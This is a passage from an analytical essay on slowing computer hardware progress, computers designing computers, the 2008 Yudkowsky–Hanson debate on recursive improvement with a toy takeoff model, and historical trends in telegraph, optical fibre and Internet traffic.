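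Progress in energy efficiency, memory and disk storage slowed too. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey estimated that the number of calculations per unit of energy doubled about every 19 months from the 1940s, but has taken more than two and a half years to double since about 2000. AI Impacts found that the price of a gigabyte of memory fell tenfold about every five years between 1957 and 2020, but at the pace since 2010, the same drop would take around 14 years. Disk prices also began to fall more slowly around 2010.

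### Supercomputers

Supercomputers can get faster even if their processors don't, because their owners can buy more processors. The TOP500 project has ranked the 500 fastest known machines twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations, measured in flop/s (arithmetic operations per second). A petaflop/s is 10^15 flop/s and an exaflop/s is 10^18 flop/s.

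The performance of the 500th machine on the TOP500 list is a good indicator of the trend, since no single huge purchase can change it much. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), who edit the list, report in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that this performance grew by 91 percent a year until 2008 and by 55 percent a year afterwards. Over 11 years, the first rate multiplies performance by about a thousand and the second by about a hundred.

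Growth in the 500th machine's performance has slowed twice more since then. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) lists the machine at 0.1337 petaflop/s in June 2014, Balci's *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) gives 2.13 petaflop/s for June 2024, and ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports 2.857 petaflop/s for November 2026. The last two growth rates in the table follow from these figures.

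| Period | Growth of the 500th machine (percent a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2008 | 91 | 13 months |
| 2008–2014 | 55 | 19 months |
| June 2014 – June 2024 | 32 | 2.5 years |
| June 2024 – November 2026 | 13 | 5.7 years |

If the growth rate from before 2008 had continued, the 500th-ranked machine would have reached about 1.4 exaflop/s by November 2026, roughly the speed of Frontier, the third-fastest machine on the actual list. The actual 500th-ranked machine is about 500 times slower.

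The combined performance of all 500 machines fell below its earlier trend later, in June 2013, and its growth has held up better. It rose about 40 percent a year, from 223 petaflop/s in June 2013 to 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026, with no second slowdown until the past few months. TOP500 describes growth since 2013 as slower than Moore's law. That is true of the 59 percent a year that Strohmaier and colleagues use for Moore's law, but the growth roughly matches a doubling every two years, which is 41 percent a year.

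### Why supercomputers slowed when they did

Strohmaier and colleagues divided the growth into two parts by looking at new machines without special-purpose chips. Performance per processor rose by a steady 45 percent a year throughout, because additional cores made up for the lack of faster ones. The number of processors per machine rose by 29 percent a year until 2008 and by only 7 percent a year afterwards. Multiplying the two factors gives

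- before 2008: 1.45 × 1.29 = 1.87
- after 2008: 1.45 × 1.07 = 1.55

which is close to the observed growth in both periods. On this account, the break of 2008 came almost entirely from buyers adding fewer processors.

In 2019, however, Strohmaier blamed the end of Dennard scaling in a conference talk reported by The Next Platform. The two explanations are compatible if disappointing chips changed what buyers did. Many of the machines near the bottom of the list belong to companies, which are sensitive to price. When new machines improved less than companies expected, they postponed buying or spent the same budget on less performance. Government laboratories near the top instead saved up an extra year or two and bought proportionally larger machines, which delayed the effect on the total until 2013. The slowdown outlasted the recession that began in 2007, which some observers had first suspected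 as the cause.

The November 2026 list has only 27 new machines, by far the fewest on record, compared with about 190 on a typical list before 2012 (TOP500, 2026). The top ten are unchanged, and LineShine, a Chinese machine that entered in June at 2.198 exaflop/s, remains first. The list's total performance grew by 25 percent in the half-year to June, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and LineShine accounted for more than half of that growth. In the half-year to November, the total grew by only 4.4 percent.

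These figures probably understate how fast the world's computing capacity is growing. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the lack of new machines to AI data centres, which are absorbing new hardware. The TOP500 list is also voluntary, and Chinese national laboratories and a large American centre keep some of their machines off it (The Next Platform, *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*). The list is therefore good evidence about scientific computing, where budgets are fairly stable, but poor evidence about total capacity since the AI boom began.

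### The cost of computation

Cost matters more than the speed of one processor to anyone who can use many processors at once. Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's performance and price series from 2007 to 2022. They measured performance with benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, which publishes two kinds of score. A speed score measures how long a computer takes to finish one task, and a rate score measures how many tasks it completes in a given time.

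Speed scores began to improve more slowly in about 2005, as one would expect from stalled clock speeds. Rate scores kept improving at nearly their old pace until about 2015, because a computer with many cores can work on many tasks at once. The slowdown therefore affected people running data centres about ten years later than people waiting for a single calculation.

After adding cloud computing and new types of chip, Coyle and Hampton conclude that the cost of computation continued to fall rapidly, with a slower decline only since the mid-2010s. That date is imprecise because they allowed their trend lines to bend only in 2005 and 2015, so a slowdown that started in 2012 could appear as one in 2015. Their benchmark results also come mainly from high-end servers, and some of their prices come from shopping sites.

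Thompson and Spanuth describe a much earlier and sharper slowdown, with growth in processor performance per dollar falling from 48 percent a year at the peak of Moore's law to 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. Over ten years, performance per dollar would improve fiftyfold at the first rate and about twofold at the second. Their price data come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and official price indices for electronics have weaknesses. Coyle and Hampton cite an estimate that about 80 percent of American electronics production is measured with indices whose quality adjustments are based on little or no research. They also cite an index based on transistor counts that shows a smaller boom in the 1990s and a milder slowdown from the late 2000s. The slowdown in performance per dollar is therefore real but probably smaller than the fall from 48 to 8 percent suggests.

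### Did specialised chips restore the old rate?

A general-purpose processor has to do many kinds of calculation reasonably well. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which most AI developers use, do fewer kinds but perform many calculations at once. A typical GPU runs at about a third of the clock speed of a general-purpose processor but performs about 100 times as many calculations in each cycle. The chipmaker Nvidia estimated in 2017 that one well-known image-recognition network ran at least 35 times faster on a GPU.

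A gain of this kind is a one-time jump in level. Suppose a user's processors improve by 8 percent a year for ten years, and once during that time the user switches to a chip 35 times faster at the same price. Performance per dollar then rises about 75-fold over the decade, an average of 54 percent a year, which looks better than Moore's law at its peak. With no second switch in the following decade, growth returns to 8 percent a year. This may partly explain why an index that includes new chip types, like Coyle and Hampton's, declines so smoothly.

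Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by around 30 percent a year at constant numerical precision, doubling every 2.6 years. This is faster than the 8 percent rate but slower than at the end of Nordhaus's record, when price-performance doubled every 14 months. Chips that calculate with fewer digits gained roughly another factor of ten, but designers can cut digits only so far. Specialised chips gave AI developers a large jump followed by respectable growth, but by this estimate they did not bring back the growth of the 1990s.

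### The market that paid for better chips

Thompson and Spanuth attribute both the long period of fast growth and its end to a feedback loop in which better processors attract more buyers, whose money pays for the next improvement. Most products go through a few rounds of this before improvement becomes too difficult or the market is full. General-purpose processors kept improving for decades as their market grew from a few military and space projects to more than two billion personal computers. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and new factories in one decade.

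The loop also discouraged competitors. Anyone who designed a specialised chip had to recover the high cost of the design before general-purpose processors caught up. At 48 percent a year, a chip with a twofold advantage loses it in less than two years. At 8 percent a year, the advantage lasts nine years. Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many chips a company must build for specialisation to pay:

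| Advantage of the specialised chip | If processors improve by 48 percent a year | If they improve by 8 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| Twice as fast | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

As processors improve more slowly, more users leave for specialised chips. This shrinks the market that pays for better processors, so the loop now works in reverse. American smartphone owners replaced their phones every 23 months in 2014 and every 31 months in 2018, and Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were keeping computers for five or six years instead of four. These figures are suggestive, but people may also replace devices less often because the old ones are good enough.

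Meanwhile, costs kept rising. By 2017 a leading-edge chip factory cost about $7 billion. Fixed costs, including the development of new manufacturing processes, grew by 13 percent a year, while the chip market grew by 5 percent. Manufacturers made up the difference by taking over the customers of companies that stopped making leading-edge chips. The number of companies with leading-edge factories fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by the mid-2010s, and one of those four then announced that it would not pursue the next generation. Thompson and Spanuth projected that, if these trends continued, the market would support only one manufacturer sometime between 2026 and 2032. They took this to show that the trends could not continue. AI data centres have since created a large new source of demand.

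This feedback loop was real, and for decades it produced fast growth with no lasting acceleration. Hennessy and Patterson's rates imply that processors became about eight times faster between 2003 and 2015, while their logarithmic growth rate fell to a twelfth of its former value. That corresponds to a p of about −0.2 in the feedback equation, which means that even the absolute gain in speed each year shrank. A positive feedback loop cannot produce that by itself. Physical limits and rising costs must have increased the difficulty of improvement faster than the loop could compensate, and the loop then amplified the slowdown.

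### A test of the 2011 curves

Nagy and colleagues based their superexponential curves on a data collection published in 2006, so later data provide an independent test of whether doubling times keep shrinking.

The curves failed for computation. The fastest supercomputer is the closest match to the data behind the curves, which also included only record-setting machines. Its performance doubled about every 13 months between 1993 and 2013, and about every 27 months from 2013 to November 2026. Secret or unlisted AI machines may be faster than LineShine, but price-performance also improved more slowly, and machine size can't explain that.

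Neither the curve proposed by Nagy and colleagues nor the rival pair of exponentials predicted the slowdown, though the pair of exponentials was less wrong. Nagy and colleagues had warned that a third trend could start at any time, and one did.

### What the slowdown implies for AI

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, the philosopher Vinding uses the slowdown as evidence against a dramatic acceleration of the world economy. Information technology has been a key driver of recent growth and is one of the main reasons to expect faster growth. But Moore's law is approaching its end, nobody knows whether another technology will replace silicon chips, and supercomputers have been falling behind their earlier trend for years. Vinding dates the slowdown in the 500th-ranked machine's performance growth to 2010, two years later than the list's editors do. Many other technologies are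 also close to physical limits. Electric motors, for example, already convert around 90 percent of their energy into motion.

When Vinding compared them, the 500 machines together were already slower than the fastest machine would have been if its 1993–2013 growth had continued. The gap has since widened. On that trend, the fastest machine would have reached about 170 exaflop/s by November 2026, almost nine times the actual total for all 500.

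The main reply is that AI developers care about the total computation they can buy, which depends on spending as well as on chips. If a company triples its spending every year while price-performance improves by 30 percent, its computation grows 3.9-fold a year, and spending accounts for about four-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Vinding anticipated this objection and answered that the rapid growth of AI training runs between 2012 and 2018 had apparently stopped and was too expensive to continue, citing DeepMind's losses of over a billion dollars in three years, but training computation has in fact continued to grow several-fold a year.

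Spending that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, and no company or country can keep that up for long. When spending stops growing, computation will grow only as fast as price-performance improves, unless AI earns enough to pay for more chips or helps design better ones.

The slowdown matters less for a sudden takeoff than for growth over decades. New chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff within days or months would have to come mostly from better software on existing machines. Vinding's argument applies to that case only if software improves no faster than hardware. Vinding believes hardware largely determines progress in software, but the slowdown of processors is not itself evidence for this.

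## Using computers to design better computers

Chip design is the closest historical case to a machine improving its successor. Over about fifty years, software has gradually taken over most of the detailed work.

### From drafting tables to design software

In 1971, when Intel released its first microprocessor, the 4004, engineers still drew chips by hand. Workers cut the shapes of each layer into large sheets of plastic film, and a camera reduced them to the size of a chip. The 4004 had about 2,300 transistors, so an engineer could check every one by eye. Checking a chip with a billion transistors, at one second each, would take 32 years.

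Circuit simulators spread in the 1970s, and logic synthesis became a commercial product in the late 1980s. Designers now describe what a chip should do in text that resembles a computer program, and software turns the text into a layout. Intel (2024) describes the main stages in a white paper on its own design computers:

- Simulation runs the description to test whether the design behaves as intended.
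- Logic synthesis translates the description into a network of gates, the small circuits that carry out elementary logical operations.
- Place and route gives every gate a position and draws the wires between them.
- Timing and physical checks find signals that would arrive too late and shapes that the factory could not make.
- Mask preparation produces the stencils through which light prints each layer of the chip.

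Even the last stage needs a lot of computation. The features on a modern chip are smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so software has to distort the shapes on the mask to compensate for blurring. At Intel this took 16,000 to 23,000 computing jobs for each complex layer (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009, *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings*).

### How much the tools saved

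The best-known estimates come from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a joint forecast by chip companies. ITRS's *Design* (2001) put the cost of designing the main chip for a handheld organiser at $15 million, compared with $342 million without the improvements in design methods since 1993. For a portable consumer device, ITRS's *Design* (2011) put the cost at $25.7 million, compared with $7.7 billion without those improvements. Better methods had therefore cut design costs about 23-fold by 2001 and 300-fold by 2011. Both ratios imply that designers' productivity grew by more than 40 percent a year, about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip.

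These figures come from a cost model. Companies would have made simpler chips rather than pay $7.7 billion to design one for a portable device. The trade site Design & Reuse also reports a complaint that a famous ITRS slide on design costs was based on one design from one company. Other estimates of productivity growth are much lower. The National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997) put it at about 20 percent a year, while chip complexity grew by about 60 percent. If that gap had persisted for ten years, a typical design team would have had to grow 18-fold.

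*Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster 2013), a conference talk, argued that the industry never felt the effects of this gap. That may be too optimistic, since in 2011 ITRS still called the cost of design the greatest threat to further progress. But the cost of ITRS's example chips rose only about 1.7-fold in ten years while the chips became far more complex, so productivity must have grown considerably faster than the 1997 forecasts assumed.

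Not all of this came from computers. Besides automatic place and route, ITRS's list of advances includes reusing finished circuit blocks and changing how engineers divide up the work. Reuse has its own feedback loop, because each finished design adds blocks that later designs can use, but it doesn't depend on faster processors.

Design tools mostly let teams design much larger chips, and very little of the gain went into designing chips faster. Designing and verifying a chip still took months or years. More complex chips need more testing, and by 2001 microprocessor projects employed twice as many engineers to verify designs as to create them.

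### How much computation goes into a chip

Intel had 64,000 servers for chip design in 2009, about 80 percent of all its servers. By 2016 it had about 130,000, and its computing capacity for chip design was 46 times what it had been in 2004 (Stettler and Krishnapura 2016, *Moore's Law*). From 2004 to 2016, the number of transistors on an Intel processor rose between 9-fold and 37-fold, depending on the chip. Each transistor therefore needed somewhat more computation to design than before. In 2024 Intel's engineers ran 273 million design jobs a week.

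The hardest calculations concern the transistors themselves. According to Stettler and Krishnapura, until about 2005 an engineer could simulate a new transistor on a desktop workstation in minutes or hours, using classical physics and a two-dimensional model. Later transistors were three-dimensional and small enough for one stray atom to disturb the current, so engineers had to use quantum mechanics. In one of Stettler and Krishnapura's examples, calculating how the current through a tiny transistor depends on the voltage would take nearly 15 years on a single processor core, but takes about a day on 20,000 cores.

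Intel has also measured how much new processors speed up this work. In 2009 its newest servers ran chip simulations up to 13 times as fast as servers with single-core processors, which Intel was still making in 2005. Between the second and fourth generations of its later server line, the gain was at most 2.4-fold. Per core, the gain was only 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold, and chip design programs can rarely use more than 32 parallel threads for one job. An engineer waiting for a particular result therefore gains much less from each new generation than in the past. The slowdown in processor improvement weakened both this feedback loop and the chip market loop.

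### The dispute of 2008

The blog Overcoming Bias hosted a long argument in 2008 about whether Moore's law was already feeding on itself. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, held that it was, because engineers use computers to design the next computers. Yudkowsky replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that using one's own output once, or only a little, is not enough to count.

Yudkowsky compared it with someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year. The person's income rises to $100,500 and stays there, and it grows exponentially only if they keep reinvesting the payments. He suggested distinguishing the two cases by giving the person an unexpected $10,000 and seeing whether their earnings rise as a result.

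The corresponding test for Intel changes its computers but not its knowledge. Suppose its engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how they worked. Yudkowsky guessed that neither would matter much. Computing power might double every 19 months with the old machines and every 17 with the new ones, instead of every 18.

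This guess implies an extremely weak feedback loop. Ten years of progress at 18 months per doubling makes computers about 100 times faster, and in Yudkowsky's example that speedup raises the growth rate by only 6 percent. A single doubling of computing power would raise it by less than 1 percent.

Commenters objected that engineers can't design modern chips without modern computers. One, GenericThinker, said that computers from 1998 could not simulate Intel's latest research chips, and that better simulation had made each recent generation of manufacturing possible. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could connect many old computers and would still spend only a small part of its income on them. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

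A former Intel engineer, who posted as Jed, then gave a more detailed account. A chip's slowest signal paths limit its speed, and finding those paths requires realistic simulations. Better simulations let engineers leave smaller safety margins. Many slow processors could not easily replace one fast one, because few people could write the necessary software. Jed thought that progress depended almost linearly on computing power, and that design cycles might be hundreds of times shorter with computers from ten years in the future.

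But Jed made an exception for the manufacturing process, which determines the number of transistors on a chip. Much of the work on a new process consists of physical experiments that faster computers would not shorten, and Jed's estimate conservatively assumed that computing power had no effect on process development. Intel could then work hundreds of times faster on redesigning chips with the same number of transistors. That would make little business sense, so Jed expected Intel to try more radical designs instead. If Jed was right, Yudkowsky was wrong about design but could still be right about Moore's law in its original sense.

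Yudkowsky said he hadn't known how heavily Intel relied on physics simulations, and asked whether Moore's law should slow down now that individual processors had stopped getting faster. Another commenter saw the stall as a problem for Jed's theory. Progress in transistor counts should have faltered after 2004 if Intel needed fast single processors, and if it could use many processors instead, it should have been able to buy more of them and get ahead of Moore's law. Jed replied that Intel could keep up by running known kinds of simulation in parallel, and that the hard part would be changing the software.

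Later evidence supports the commenters on the old machines. Intel technologists Stettler and Krishnapura wrote that continuing Moore's law would become impossible without supercomputers. In 2015, one of Intel's machines for simulating transistors reached 0.83 petaflop/s, about three times the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2005. With computers ten years older, Intel would have needed several of the world's largest machines for this one part of its research. Stettler and Krishnapura had an interest in saying supercomputers were necessary, because Intel sells supercomputer processors, but it is hard to explain why Intel used such a large machine if the simulations were unimportant.

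The fact that designers need computers doesn't mean that better machines would have made progress much faster. A laboratory can't work without electricity, but doubling the supply would not double its discoveries. The computing power Intel used for design grew 46-fold while progress in processors slowed. Some of the extra computation may have prevented a worse slowdown, but nothing suggests that it raised the growth rate.

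Tyler agreed that Intel's chips had little direct effect on Intel, but thought this was the wrong thing to measure. The chips also help people elsewhere who write design tools, build other components and publish useful information, and their work eventually reaches Intel. This wider loop is surely real, but it is very hard to test because it includes most of the economy. Yudkowsky's thought experiment would have to give everyone better computers.

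### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the word "recursive". It could mean growth that accelerates, in which case nobody knew whether Yudkowsky's examples qualified. Or it could mean a circle of factors that each encourage the next, but such circles can exist without acceleration. Hanson also thought Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest economic growth models include.

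Yudkowsky answered that he meant a change in the equation, from y = F(t), where a quantity grows with time, to dy/dt = F(y), where its current level determines how fast it grows. He accepted that this change need not produce an explosion, and could even slow growth if the returns were poor enough. For Intel, he said, the question was whether a large change in its computing power would have a tremendous effect on its progress or only a fractional one. Hanson asked where he would draw the line between the two.

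There is no natural dividing line. Yudkowsky's test measures how much the loop contributes to the exponent p in the feedback equation.

### If the researchers ran on the chips

To show what a strong loop would look like, Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's researchers were software running on Intel's chips. A chip twice as fast would then let them think twice as fast. He also assumed that the rest of the economy, including robots, sensors and factories, ran at the same speed as the researchers.

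Let t be calendar time in months, y the research time that the researchers experience, and s the speed of the chips, starting at 1. If speed doubles every 18 months of research time, then

s = e^(ky), with k = ln 2 / 18 ≈ 0.0385 per month.

Researchers running at speed s experience s months of research in one calendar month, so

dy/dt = s = e^(ky).

Moving the terms with y to one side and integrating from the start gives

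(1 − e^(−ky)) / k = t,

and therefore

s = 1 / (1 − kt).

Speed reaches 2 after 13 months, 4 after 19.5 and 8 after 22.7. The formula diverges at t = 1/k, which is 26 months. Its derivative is ds/dt = ks², the feedback equation with p = 2.

Yudkowsky later gave a simpler version in which the researchers move to new chips only after each full doubling, which lengthens the total to 36 months. Both versions pass the test that he thought Intel would fail, because progress would immediately become 64 times faster if the researchers received chips six doublings ahead of their own.

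Yudkowsky stressed that none of this was realistic. It is still worth asking which assumptions produce the explosion.

One assumption is that progress depends on research time rather than calendar time. For human researchers the two have always passed at the same rate, so the historical record fits both ideas equally well. But the assumption is reasonable, because engineers' work causes the progress. If so, temporary obstacles also matter less. If chips stopped improving for ten years of research time, researchers running 64 times faster than humans would get past the obstacle in eight weeks.

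The derivation makes the much stronger assumption that everything else speeds up too. If factories and experiments keep their present speed, researchers who think 64 times faster will spend most of their time waiting. The derivation also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, but there is good evidence that this is false.

### Harder ideas and slow experiments

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared growth with the number of researchers in several industries. It found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad cites this estimate. If the first doubling had taken a fixed staff 18 months, the same staff would have needed 27 years for a recent one.

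The years from 1971 to 2014, to which this estimate refers, contain about 21 doublings at two years each. An 18-fold increase over 21 doublings means that each one required about 15 percent more research than the one before. In Yudkowsky's derivation, the research needed for a given percentage gain then rises as s^0.2, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. The equation becomes

ds/dt = ks^1.8

with the same k. The first doubling takes 13.8 months instead of 13, and the formula diverges after 32 months instead of 26. Ideas that get harder to find at the historical rate would hardly delay the explosion.

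This may be surprising, since people often cite the 18-fold figure as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an earlier draft, helps explain it by objecting that constant exponential growth is a strange standard for judging research. By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times its original level, so a later doubling added vastly more transistors than an early one. Needing 18 or 25 times as many researchers for a later doubling seems modest in comparison.

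In Yudkowsky's scenario, rising difficulty alone would prevent acceleration only if the research needed doubled with every doubling of speed. Over 21 doublings, it would grow two-million-fold instead of 18-fold. Human researchers needed more and more colleagues only because they didn't get faster along with the chips.

Slow experiments matter much more. Suppose a third of the work towards each doubling is experiments and construction that can't go faster, and researchers switch to new chips after each doubling. The table combines these assumptions with the 15 percent increase in difficulty.

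| Assumption | First five doublings (months) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's scenario | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3, 1.1 | infinite after 36 months |
| Each doubling needs 15 percent more work | 18, 10.4, 6.0, 3.4, 2.0 | infinite after 42 months |
| A third of the work has a fixed speed | 18, 12, 9, 7.5, 6.8 | doubling time approaches 6 months |
| Both | 18, 13.8, 11.9, 11.4, 11.8 | growth slows again |

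With fixed-speed experiments alone, growth becomes three times as fast and then stays exponential. With rising difficulty as well, the fastest doubling takes more than 11 months, and the ninth is already slower than the first. The one-third share is only an example, but any fixed share rules out the explosion and, if difficulty also rises, eventually makes growth slow down. The researchers could avoid this limit only by doing fewer experiments or making the equipment faster.

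Yudkowsky considered this problem in 2013 and compared slow equipment to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor. He thought that people limit most research, since most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep. In astronomy and particle physics, by contrast, scientists schedule every minute of the apparatus. Chip factories also run day and night, so by this test equipment limits much of chip manufacturing too.

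By then he had also stopped expecting Moore's law to contribute much to an intelligence explosion, because an AI could improve its own software or spread to existing computers without waiting for new factories.

### AI in chip design

AI developers have begun to automate parts of chip design that earlier software left to people. The best-known attempt is in floorplanning, or deciding where a chip's large blocks should go. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could do this in under six hours, while human engineers needed months. They found that its layouts matched or beat the engineers' in power use, performance and area. Google has since used the method, which it now calls AlphaChip, in several generations of its AI chips.

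Other specialists doubted the result. A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that commercial software and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually did better. Igor Markov, an engineer at Synopsys, which sells competing design software, argued that the *Nature* paper left out details needed to reproduce it. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had used far less computing power and had not first trained the system on other chips. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum but did not retract the paper.

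Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts work, but it doesn't show that they beat the best alternatives, because outsiders can't compare them on Google's own chip designs. The dispute is mainly about whether AI outperforms older software, which had already automated much of the layout work.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write programs and automatic tests to select the best ones. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future AI chip, and that engineers had accepted their removal. The clearest gain in speed is in mask preparation, and it came more from AI hardware than from AI itself. Nvidia announced in 2023 that 500 of its GPU systems could do mask calculations that had required 40,000 conventional systems.

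None of this shortens the time a chip spends in the factory. The Semiconductor Industry Association put that time at about 12 weeks on average in 2021, and at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, including three for the layout, and another four to make. Instant layout would shorten the total from 28 months to 25. If AI made the entire design instant, companies could produce new chips seven times as often, but the chips would still use transistors that existing factories can make. Better transistors require a new manufacturing process, and developing one takes rounds of factory experiments that can each last months.

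## Communication from the telegraph to the Internet

Engineers who build networks also use them, so better communication could speed up its own improvement, just as better computers help engineers design better chips. Progress in communication has at least three measures, which have changed very differently over time. Message speed is how soon a message arrives, capacity is how much data a link can carry each second, and traffic is how much data people actually send.

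### The transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858, every message between Europe and North America crossed the ocean by ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable opened that August, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts it as a discontinuity equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate.

The calculation uses an imaginary message of 140 characters and asks how fast it crosses the ocean, including the time needed to transmit all of it. The fastest ships in the data averaged 10.98 knots in 1841 and 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of 0.2113 knots a year. The cable reached the equivalent of about 455 knots, and at the ships' rate of progress that gain would have taken

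(454.8 − 14.15) / 0.2113 ≈ 2,085 years.

A second cable, in 1866, was 78 times as fast as the first. AI Impacts compares it with the average trend since 1841, which included the first cable and was about 26 knots a year. The second discontinuity was equal to 1,335 years of progress at that rate. It would be about 165,000 years if measured against the trend for ships alone.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that ship speeds grew linearly. If they grew exponentially, at 1.7 percent a year, the first cable was about 200 years ahead of the trend. The second cable was only about 12 years ahead under the same assumption, because the trend since 1841 would already be very steep. The 1858 jump is large either way, but the figure of thousands of years comes mostly from assuming linear growth.

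According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took 16 hours to send over the first transatlantic cable, partly because the signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. A long undersea cable also stores electric charge, which blurs each pulse, so operators have to leave time between pulses. One engineer tried to solve the problem by raising the voltage, but this destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages, and the cable failed within six weeks. Reliable service did not begin until July 1866.

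This history makes a feedback loop very unlikely. No cable crossed the Atlantic during the eight years engineers took to achieve the 78-fold improvement, so they had to coordinate by ship. They learned from the failure, but people learn from failures in every technology. The telegraph had also already been working on land for about two decades. AI Impacts chose a narrow measure, speed across one ocean, and expected this to make a discontinuity more likely.

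A single change, from ships to cables, therefore explains the jump. AI Impacts found no further discontinuity of more than ten years in its data, which end in 1929. Signal speed also had little room left to improve. Electric signals in a good modern cable travel at about 80 percent of the speed of light, and light in an optical fibre at about 70 percent. Fibre's advantage is that it carries far more data at once.

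### How optical fibre left the trend smooth

A signal weakens and blurs as it travels, so engineers can trade capacity for distance. They often measure performance as the product of the two, in bits per second times kilometres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump in this measure between 1840 and 2015 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and none in the capacity of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018. In 2023, AI Impacts added a note that the analysis contains uncorrected errors, which it thinks are unlikely to change the conclusion.

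The result for 1840–2015 depends on the shape of the trend. AI Impacts used a double exponential, as Kurzweil did for computing, because it fits the data well. With an ordinary exponential, optical fibre would be a discontinuity of 27 years, or about 17 times the trend level. The "smooth" trend therefore accelerates strongly.

There is also a reason to think that the 27-year figure exaggerates the jump. The data include only the main types of system and leave out the small improvements between them. The best coaxial cable system of 1975, made of copper, carried 274 megabits per second and needed a repeater, which restores the signal, about every kilometre. The first commercial fibre system carried only 45 megabits per second, but its repeaters could be 10 kilometres apart. The products are

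- coaxial cable: 274 × 1 = 274
- optical fibre: 45 × 10 = 450

so fibre started out only about 1.6 times as good. AI Impacts puts the difference at no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress at the rate of the time.

An invention can transform an industry without a visible jump. People start using it when it is slightly better than the old technology, and most of its advantage comes from later improvements. On a chart, it appears as a change of slope, or as part of a curve that was already steepening.

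Engineers also made the next large advance in small steps. Early fibre systems converted the light into an electric signal at every repeater and then back into light. Optical amplifiers, which came into use in the 1990s, strengthen the light directly and can handle many wavelengths at once, so one fibre can carry several signals, each on its own wavelength. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, recall that around 1990 telephone companies and most of their suppliers saw no need for multiple wavelengths, and that around 1995 the industry thought eight would be enough for the foreseeable future.

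Suppose capacity on a route has been growing by 40 percent a year, and a new cable uses eight wavelengths where the last one, three years earlier, used one. At that rate, an eightfold gain would take 6.2 years. It took three, so the discontinuity is about three years, well below AI Impacts' threshold. Going from eight wavelengths to 64 in another three years would produce the same discontinuity.

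Transatlantic capacity grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001, but 15 years of stagnation followed. AI Impacts suspects that telecommunications companies invested too much during the dot-com bubble. If so, outside money made the growth happen earlier than it otherwise would have.

### The traffic burst of 1995–96

Internet traffic is a much better candidate for a self-reinforcing jump. Until 1995, the main American backbone, the long-distance links between local networks, was NSFNET. The National Science Foundation paid for it, and its operators measured the traffic carefully. Coffman and Odlyzko, then at AT&T, combined those measurements with their own estimates for the commercial backbones that replaced NSFNET.

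| December | US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Growth since the previous figure (using the middle of each range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | no earlier figure |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2.0-fold |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2-fold |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9-fold |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0-fold |
| 1995 | unknown | unknown |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92-fold in two years |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2.2-fold |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2.0-fold |
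| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.0-fold |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2.1-fold |

Traffic doubled about every 12 months before the burst, every 3.7 months during it, and every 11 to 13 months afterwards. The burst raised the level of traffic but caused almost no lasting change in its growth rate. By December 1996, traffic was about 23 times what the old trend would have given. This put it only about 4.5 years ahead of that trend, because traffic was already doubling every year. AI Impacts' method would not count this as a discontinuity.

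The size of the burst is uncertain because the figures up to 1994 cover NSFNET alone, and some traffic had already moved to private networks by the end of that year. If NSFNET carried only half of the total in December 1994, there would still have been a burst, but traffic would have grown 46-fold in two years instead of 92-fold, doubling every 4.3 months.

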